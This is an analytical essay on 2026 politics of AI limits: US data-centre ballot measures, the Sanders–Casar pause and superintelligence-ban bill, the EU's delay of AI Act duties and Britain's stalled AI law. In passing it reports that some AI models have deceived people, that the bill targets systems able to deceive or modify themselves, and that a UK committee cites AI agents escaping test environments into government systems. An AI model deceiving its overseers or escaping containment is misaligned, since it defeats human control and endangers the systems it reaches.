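The firm also asked how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI. Most respondents (54%) chose creating well-paid jobs, while 17% chose giving people money and 15% wanted no intervention. To pay for a programme, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Trump and Harris voters liked the tax on AI companies about equally but disagreed about the wealth tax. A tax aimed specifically at those who gain most from AI may therefore attract Republicans who dislike taxing the rich in general.

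Blue Rose Research then combined experiments, run between January 2025 and March 2026, that tested more than 1,000 political videos. Populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The message of one is that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that big corporations plan to keep all the profits. It includes a promise of a guaranteed job for anyone who loses theirs to AI, with income protected up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, all at the expense of corporations and billionaires.

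The video is fully populist, but its plan contains no limit on AI. The firm measured whether viewers became more likely to support Democrats, not whether they wanted a pause or stricter rules. The tests also don't show how much of the effect came from anger at corporations and how much from the promise of a guaranteed income, which would probably be popular whatever had caused the layoffs. They do suggest that a party can turn resentment of AI's winners into votes by promising compensation, without having to slow AI.

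Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) found the same preference in an early June survey of 1,000 adults, who could choose several policies from a list that included both kinds. About 40% wanted to tax AI companies and data centres and pay the money to all Americans as a dividend, 37% wanted free retraining and 36% wanted easier access to unemployment benefits. Only 18% wanted to ban AI. A ban is the harshest limit, so its low score doesn't show that people reject milder ones, and 36% wanted to end tax breaks and other incentives for data centres.

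## Data centre bans and the Sanders–Casar pause bill in the United States

Survey respondents can support a limit on AI without having to live with it, but in 2026 Americans also had real limits to decide on. Dozens of towns voted on data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI systems, and nearly all chose restrictions. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much bigger limit, a halt to advanced AI development. Most voters polled supported it, but it has not become law.

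### Moratoriums in the states

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centres. These are the largest data centres, and their thousands of servers need a lot of electricity and a steady supply of cooling water. Her order stops state permits for up to a year while regulators write standards on energy, water and the environment, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

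New York did not give up much with its statewide moratorium on data centres. Companies had mostly put their largest data centres in other states. The halted projects were worth $10 billion, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), which is about 0.4% of the state's annual output. Much of that money would have gone on imported chips.

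Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Its legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Her veto fits the claim that people in stagnant places want growth too much to accept limits, but it may not reflect the views of the town's voters. In November, Maine elected a new governor, Hannah Pingree, who wants to pause data centre construction.

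By July, legislators had proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen states, mostly without success. Moratoriums passed more easily at the local level, where dozens of governments adopted them. Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000 people, voted in June on a permanent ban, and early results showed it winning easily (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). By 11 August, voters had decided four local measures and favoured tighter limits every time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

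### Electricity bills, tax breaks and jobs

Hochul said that progress should not bring higher utility bills, noise or depleted water supplies. Campaigners heard about bills most often. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, said people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). He also objected that companies were choosing sites mainly in Black communities, which would be left with the pollution.

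A data centre's effect on household electricity bills depends partly on how regulators divide the cost of new power stations and lines. Suppose a utility with a million household customers has to spend an extra $100 million a year to supply new data centres. If the data centres pay all of it, household bills don't change. If they pay half and households cover the rest, each household pays $50 more a year.

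An elected commission regulates Georgia's utilities. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, after a campaign in which data centres and utility bills were major issues. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won a third seat in November 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. A state could address much of the complaint about utility bills without stopping construction if it made data centres pay their full costs.

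Tax breaks caused resentment too. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and the campaign group Good Jobs First projects that this will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion, or about $100 for each Texan. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters saw "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centres. This is close to zero-sum thinking, but it may be correct, since uncollected tax can't pay for schools. It would be wrong only if the data centres wouldn't have come without the tax break.

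Supporters reply that data centres bring overdue growth and tax revenue to stagnant regions, an argument Fortune (2025) described after that year's elections. They can also cite Goldman Sachs's estimate that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, or about 0.2% of all American jobs, which Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The bank also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, so data centre construction may so far have created more jobs than employers say AI has eliminated. But the construction jobs end when a data centre is finished, and running it takes few people, so a town's lasting gains have to come mainly from taxes.

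### Port Washington's vote on tax money

The dispute in Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee, was about those taxes. Many American cities use tax increment financing to pay for the roads, sewers and water mains that a large development needs. Typically, the city borrows the money and repays it with the extra property tax from the development. Until the city has repaid the debt, none of that extra tax goes to the ordinary budgets of the city, the county or the schools.

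Suppose a city borrows $100 million at 5% interest for a data centre that adds $1 billion to the value of its taxable property. At a tax rate of 1.5%, the data centre pays $15 million a year, and the city needs a little over eight years to repay the loan. After that, the city can spend the $15 million a year on other things, which is a lot for a small city. But if the company abandons the project after the roads are built, residents may have to repay the loan.

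A local group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, petitioned for a rule requiring voter approval of any tax increment district worth more than $10 million. On 7 April 2026, 66% voted in favour, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). The rule doesn't ban data centres, and it wouldn't apply to a company that paid for its own roads and pipes, so people who wanted the growth but distrusted the financing had a reason to vote for it.

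### The November ballot measures

Many more towns voted on 3 November. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data centres. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney. In Ohio, the campaign group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments against hyperscale data centres in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. Across the country, 77% of those who voted on data centre measures opposed development.

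Citizens had started more than half of the measures, so the votes probably took place where opposition was already strong. But opposition is strong in the rest of the country too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Asked whether they would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area", 61% were opposed, 14% were in favour and 25% were neutral. Of those who took a side, about 81% were opposed, close to the share in the local votes.

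The question mentioned neither jobs nor tax revenue, and residents of a town that expected a lot of either might answer differently. Opposition had also risen quickly from 49% in February and March. Among Republicans, it rose from 39% to 54% by the summer. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and their answers changed by about as much, so the rise was not due to a change in who answered.

Fear of AI does not explain the change. Over the same months, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. In the summer survey, people's use of AI also had little effect on their view of data centres.

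| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to have a negative impact on the US | Oppose data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| Once to a few times | 40% | 60% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 60% |

People who use AI frequently are far less pessimistic about it than other people, but they are almost as likely to oppose a data centre nearby. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence that the voter wants AI itself to slow down, since they may use a chatbot every day and want the servers somewhere else.

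Many opponents would also accept less than a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose standards instead. Only 6% wanted neither a ban nor standards.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had already tried to turn opposition to data centres into a national limit on AI. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres nationwide. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers.

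The bill that he and Casar announced on 3 September would pause advanced AI development itself until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get federal approval before releasing it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause has no end date and could last for years, because new federal departments often take that long to become fully operational.

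The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that could easily be modified to match human performance would also count. This definition is broader than the usual one, which covers only AI far beyond human ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

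This definition matters more for growth than the pause does. It would permanently ban AI that merely matched people at most work, the kind that growth models predict would raise living standards fastest. Some current AI models have deceived people, so a strict regulator could also ban products that companies already sell.

Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the government to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using export controls.

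In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders bases his argument on the risk of losing control of AI. He uses populist language, setting the American people against "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", but says nothing there about jobs or who gets rich. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill out of the same concern about losing control.

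The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January.

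### What 68% support means

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal soon after the announcement. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

Common Dreams paraphrases the question instead of quoting it. In the paraphrase, voters were asked whether they supported a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligent programs, with no mention of harm to growth, jobs or America's position against China. If the full question also left this out, the result shows that people like the idea of stopping dangerous AI, but not how much they would give up to do it.

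The question also combined the pause with the ban, so respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. It didn't offer a milder option either. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a ban on more powerful AI won easily against no regulation but lost by three to one against safety standards, and the Sanders–Casar bill might do the same.

The pollster's politics could have affected the wording but are unlikely to explain a 43-point lead. In 2026, other pollsters also found large majorities in favour of slower AI development or stricter rules. The support is probably real, though it may not last once people hear arguments about costs.

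### Trump's argument about China

President Trump makes that argument mostly by pointing to competition with China. He has warned states that regulating AI reduces employment and helps China gain ground. At the United Nations in September, he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

One town's data centre ban hardly affects the race with China, because the company can build elsewhere. The argument about China is much stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill, since its pause would begin without waiting for an agreement with China. If the new department took so long to write its rules that America's lead ran out, China could overtake the United States. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to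 how much risk it will tolerate. That is a good answer to companies that prefer voluntary commitments, but it does not address the risk that China would overtake the United States during a pause.

Trump's argument works only if the winner can control the AI it builds. Sanders thinks the companies are already losing control, in which case finishing first would not help. Trump also treats AI as a contest with one winner, which may be right about military power but is mostly wrong about growth. If Chinese companies built better AI, American businesses could still become more productive by using or copying it, unless the American or Chinese government stopped them.

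Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, took a position between the two. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for a deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, that each side could enforce and verify. Trump's objection would be much weaker under such a deal, but China would have to agree to it.

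### A majority in favour of AI

Others oppose a slowdown because they want more people to benefit from AI. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that moratoriums and refused permits could waste America's lead. The authors think redistribution comes too late, because a society has to produce wealth before it can share it. They would spread the technology itself so that people can use it to earn more.

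Their best evidence is that AI often helps weaker workers most. In a large study of customer support, agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour. The least experienced and least skilled agents improved by 34%, while the best hardly improved. This would answer the complaint that AI enriches only people at the top, if employers pay the improved workers more. Employers could also respond by replacing experienced staff with cheaper beginners.

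The essay uses polling by Echelon Insights to look for a majority coalition in support of AI. Two enthusiastic groups make up 30% of voters, and a group of mostly suburban graduates who are only slightly negative about AI would add another 12%. The authors also hope to win over many of the "Passive Youth", who are 18% of voters and sceptical but not firmly opposed. Even with everyone in the first three groups, the coalition would need more than two-fifths of these young people to reach a majority.

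The Annenberg results suggest that spreading AI may not be enough to get data centres built. Even among frequent AI users, 60% oppose a data centre nearby. Young adults, whom the coalition needs, are the most opposed age group, at 70%. The paper partly anticipates this problem, since it says that companies must offer communities a tangible local benefit. In New York, Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, likewise wanted local governments to be free to make deals with companies that promised enough in return.

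### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many of the winners had promised to restrict data centres. Campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television advertisements that featured data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with money from the AI industry, spent millions of dollars with little success.

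Candidates clearly thought the issue would win votes, but voters may have cared more about other things. Ruddock points out that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that voters were also worried about grocery prices, corruption and immigration raids. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, presented data centres as part of the high cost of living. A voter who supported him because of her electricity bill would not necessarily support a pause in AI research.

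Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is consistent with an earlier survey, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which asked people in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the highest share for any of the eight issues. People who see little difference between the parties on AI have less reason to base their vote on it.

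By contrast, salience hardly matters on a local ballot measure. The question has its own line on the ballot, so a voter can vote against a data centre without setting aside her views on immigration or inflation, and her vote counts just as much if her preference is mild.

### Why towns stopped data centres and Congress did not pause AI

Decision-making rules explain part of the difference. Citizens can put measures on the ballot in 23 states, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, but not nationally. A bill in Congress normally needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators and a majority in the House, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of both chambers must vote to override him. A governor can act much faster, as Hochul did.

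A local ban and a national pause also require people to give up different things. A town that bans a data centre loses some tax revenue and construction work, but its residents can still use AI that runs on servers elsewhere. They avoid the noise and the demand for water, and keep nearly all of whatever growth AI brings. A country that paused AI development would have to wait for better systems. People could vote for a local ban and reject a national pause without contradicting themselves, so the success of local bans is weak evidence of how much growth Americans would give up.

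This works only while other places are willing to build. If enough states stop, the local limits start to amount to a national one. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reports that about two-fifths of planned capacity is in states that want a pause. Most of the data centres due in 2027 are already under construction. But *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that companies will add another 62 gigawatts in 2028, most of it not yet under construction, and calls a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk.

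Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during her campaign for a data centre moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. The legislature will already be in session when she takes office in January, so the decision may fall to legislators who also have to think about the tax revenue.

Most politicians can also satisfy voters without supporting a halt. In *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, Data Center Watch (2026) examined the positions of 393 people who had won seats in Congress. Of these, 62% supported regulating data centres or attaching conditions to them, while only 16% supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. Even among the Democrats, only 23% supported one. Of the 34 elected governors it examined, 35% did. If so few members of Congress support a halt to building data centres, which are unpopular,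 Congress is unlikely to pass a halt to AI development soon.

Weaker national rules have a better chance of passing. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

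## How the European Union and Britain weighed AI rules against growth

American voters wanted limits on AI that Congress had not passed. Europe's governments acted earlier. The European Union adopted a broad AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, and Britain's Labour Party won an election that year after promising to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. Both economies were growing slowly. The EU has since postponed a large part of its law, and Britain has not written one, though there is little sign that voters asked for the EU's delay or Britain's lack of a law.

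### Draghi's diagnosis and the AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules took effect in stages. Bans on a few practices and a duty to train staff applied from February 2025. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed in August 2025.

The longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems. Some systems count as high-risk because of how people use them, for example to sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Others are part of a product that already has to meet safety rules, such as a lift or a medical device. The maker of a high-risk system has to assess its risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses and a year later for systems in products.

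In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on competitiveness for the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*, he concluded that Europe had missed the digital revolution, that its productivity was falling further behind America's, and that regulation was partly to blame. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, quotes his warning that too much regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". Draghi also argued that Europe's public budgets depend on productivity growth. Europe's workforce is shrinking, and he warned that without faster productivity growth it would be unable to finance its social model.

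That November, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The European Commission has since proposed ten packages of changes, called omnibuses, to laws in areas ranging from farming to defence. The Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed on 19 November 2025, was part of the seventh package. The Commission wrote in *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) that simplification aims to make the economy "more competitive and prosperous".

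The expected direct savings were small. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the AI changes to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, a little less than one euro per resident. More than half of that would have come from dropping the duty to train staff, and between €68 million and €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules. The omnibus will raise growth noticeably only if it leads companies to build and use much more AI. The Commission did not separately estimate such effects. It skipped the usual impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", although Parliament had asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal.

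Even if Draghi was right about productivity, the AI Act may have had little to do with it, since most of the law's requirements had not yet taken effect. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued in 2024 that European technology companies suffer more from the lack of a true digital single market and from immigration policies that keep out talent, according to a repost of The Next Web's article.

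### What moved and what stayed

The European Parliament approved the final law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. In the Council's announcement of the final vote, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, said the EU was "creating the conditions for innovation and growth to thrive in the single market".

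| Rule | Original date | New date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months later |
| National schemes for testing AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
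| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 | New |

The delay could become permanent for some products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would have applied to it under the old timetable. Companies update AI often, so the exemption may not last long.

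Legislators kept the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and its existing bans, but they weakened the duty to train staff, which was already in force. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, an independent guide, is therefore almost right to conclude that nothing already in force was rolled back. The Commission had wanted to remove the training duty from companies altogether, so its savings estimate was probably too high for the law that passed.

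The EU therefore loosened its rules on using AI much more than its rules on developing it. Banks and hospitals have longer to prepare, while developers of powerful new models have the same duties as before. This may do more for growth in the next few years than loosening the rules on developers would, because most European companies buy AI rather than build it. The choice also makes the omnibus weak evidence of whether the EU would give up growth to slow the most dangerous systems.

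### Objections to the delay

Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, civil society groups and trade unions called on it to halt "any attempts to reopen" the AI Act and other digital laws. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, objected to the delay and the weaker training duty, and thought the proposals went far beyond the "targeted modification" the Commission described. Europe's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed weakening the training duty.

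Industry groups replied that companies could not comply with rules whose technical details did not yet exist. The technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE complained of "artificial time pressure" in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) and wanted more changes once the deadline had moved. Raouna pointed to the new ban on deepfakes as proof that progress must "go hand in hand with the protection of our fundamental values". The ban protects people from a serious harm, but it does not help a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027.

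There is little evidence of what the public wanted. When the Commission invited comments in autumn 2025, business representatives asked for a later start to the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and individual citizens saw no need for a delay. People who respond to consultations are rarely typical of the public. In a seven-country experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg ran a month after the Commission's proposal, Germans clearly preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask about a delay, and Germans who want safe AI might accept 16 more months if they thought the rules would then work better.

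### Why did the EU delay?

The official reason, given in the regulation's preamble, is more practical than Raouna's speech suggests. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A standard turns a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into tests that a company can run. Without one, each company has to guess what regulators will accept, and its costs rise. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason and adds that work on the standards is continuing.

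Missing standards do not seem to fully explain the delay. The Commission proposed starting the duties for high-risk uses six months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and no later than December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Council and Parliament both rejected this trigger and chose fixed dates. They picked the latest dates that the Commission's version would have allowed. Fixed dates help companies plan, but also give them the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

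Lobbying may account for part of this. DIGITALEUROPE says it has led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025, and it published detailed recommendations five months before the Commission's proposal. CCIA Europe, another technology lobby, asked for exactly the fixed dates that became law, but it also wanted companies to have a year to start marking AI-generated content, and they got four months. Telecoms companies wanted the high-risk duties to start a year after the standards were in place, and SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates linked to standards. Neither succeeded. EU leaders had also called for simplification before DIGITALEUROPE's campaign began, so lobbyists probably had more influence on how the EU loosened the Act than on whether it did.

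PYMNTS reports that the Trump administration criticised the AI Act and pressed the Commission in trade talks to remove rules that it thought too hard on American companies. This pressure may have made the Commission keener to simplify, but its effect is hard to see in the rules that American companies care about most. The duties for general-purpose models, which American companies dominate, survived. The omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office direct supervision of most systems built on a company's own model, and the new ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

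Growth dependence fits what officials said, from Draghi's warning about the social model to Raouna's speech. But these statements are weak evidence, because a government that gave in to lobbyists would also talk about growth. A better test would compare the 27 member states. If pressure on budgets drove the delay, governments with large debts and ageing populations should have argued for looser rules than governments with healthy finances did. If lobbying drove it, support for looser rules should have been strongest among governments with the largest technology and manufacturing companies. Negotiating papers and records of lobbyists' meetings could show which pattern is closer to what happened.

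If the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, missing standards were not the main obstacle.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That July, in the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would seek appropriate legislation and announced no bill. In January 2025 they launched an AI Opportunities Action Plan to raise growth, with special zones where data centres could get planning permission and power faster. A month later they renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests models, the AI Security Institute. Ministers delayed the bill, at one point because they wanted a broader one that also covered copyright.

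Pressure for an AI law grew in 2026 under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. In September, after Parliament's human rights committee had called for comprehensive AI legislation, a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing rules "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). But at the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

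Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading model there. John Buyers, a lawyer, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on other people's work without permission risks a lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Still, if Narayan is right about energy and data centres, a ban on building superintelligence in Britain would have almost no effect on growth, so his reason for refusing one must be that it would be pointless rather than that it would hurt growth.

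In mid-October, the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). On 30 November, Burnham told senior MPs that international principles should come before a British AI law. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he acknowledged some safeguards might be necessary sooner, but the government has no timetable for a bill.

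On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a law that would require companies to have their models independently tested before release. He worried that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it took such a step (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also fear that a new regulator could cost the AI Security Institute its early access to American systems. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

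He argues that Britain has a weak bargaining position because the best models come from abroad and a company that dislikes British rules could sell elsewhere. The EU already has compulsory duties for general-purpose models, and the large American companies still operate there, so a law need not drive them away. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so leaving Britain would cost a company much less than leaving the EU. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

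### Do safety rules cost growth or create it?

Byrne's committee had published the opposite case in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, the economy would be about £120 billion larger at the lower figure and up to £400 billion larger at the higher one.

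The committee thinks Britain will get these gains only if people and businesses trust AI enough to use it. It believes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and entered government systems have damaged that trust. It identified ten gaps in the rules, including the lack of any legal right to test a model before release or power to stop one. On this view, safety rules help growth. Some researchers Niestadt cites make a similar case for the AI Act.

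The argument that rules encourage people to use AI by building trust is reasonable for products that hospitals and banks buy, since a buyer who can't judge a system may wait until somebody has checked it. It is less convincing for chatbots, because distrust does not always keep people from using AI. Some of the most frequent users in the Annenberg survey expected it to harm the country. The argument also doesn't apply to a pause, which would keep better systems from people no matter how much they trusted them.

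The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) offers a different way to win trust. The institute, which the former prime minister founded, uses "techlash" to mean public fear of AI in many rich countries. Its polling found that 45% of British adults saw AI as a risk to society, while 16% saw it as an opportunity. It traces much of this fear to older grievances about the cost of living, jobs and failing public services.

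The institute warns governments against imposing moratoriums. It compares them to the decisions made after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and partly blames those decisions for decades of stagnation in nuclear energy. It recommends that governments instead use AI to fix everyday problems in public services where many people will notice the improvement, then use the goodwill to attempt larger reforms. It also wants them to prepare programmes for workers who lose their jobs and to build up independent testing of AI systems.

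The institute depends heavily on money from Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, a supplier of data centres for AI, so its argument needs careful checking but shouldn't be dismissed for that reason. Visible benefits could help if people doubt AI because they expect nothing from it. But a faster doctor's appointment doesn't protect a translator's income, and in the experiment in Britain and Sweden, news that the gains would be widely shared persuaded mainly people whose jobs were fairly safe.

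The institute also notes that 76% of people in India and 68% in China trust AI, and attributes this to how those countries have presented AI as a chance for growth. But people there have also lived through decades of fast growth, so a British government that copied the message might not get the same result.

### Why governments might want growth more than voters do

The institute's poll and Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment both suggest that the public is more worried about AI than the government's decisions reflect, though neither measured British opinion of a specific bill. Growth dependence could explain the gap if it affects governments more than voters.

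If the higher productivity estimate is right and a third of the extra output goes to the government in taxes, the Treasury would collect about £13 billion more after one year and about £130 billion a year more after ten. It would get this money whether the gains went to nurses or to shareholders. In Hirschman's tunnel, the government benefits when either lane moves. A driver in the stationary lane benefits only if her own lane starts to move or the government passes some of the money on to her, so she can reasonably distrust a boom that the finance minister is counting on.

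The incentive is weaker if foreign companies take most of the profits and pay their taxes elsewhere. Ministers may also hope that growth will win them votes or keep extreme parties out of power, although the measured effect of growth on those parties is small.

Britain's behaviour fits this explanation only in part. Officials were divided, roughly as it predicts. In the week before Reynolds spoke for the business department, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm. But the government is also seeking powers to inspect AI companies and trying to organise a global agreement on safety, which it would not do if it cared only about growth. And even a country with no debt would share Reynolds's fear of losing access to AI if it bought the technology from abroad.

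The gap may have a simpler cause. Few people choose a party for its AI policy, so a government can ignore majority opinion on AI at little risk, whatever the state of its budget. If that is the cause, public opinion would influence policy more as voters came to care more about AI, even if budgets stayed tight, whereas if budgets are the real constraint, ministers would keep resisting limits even after AI became a major election issue.

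The Manchester Compact could help to show whether ministers are reluctant to legislate because they depend on growth or because they fear losing access. If the United States joined an agreement that required testing before release, companies could no longer avoid testing by leaving Britain, which would remove Reynolds's main objection to a British law. If ministers still refused to legislate, dependence on growth would be a more likely reason.
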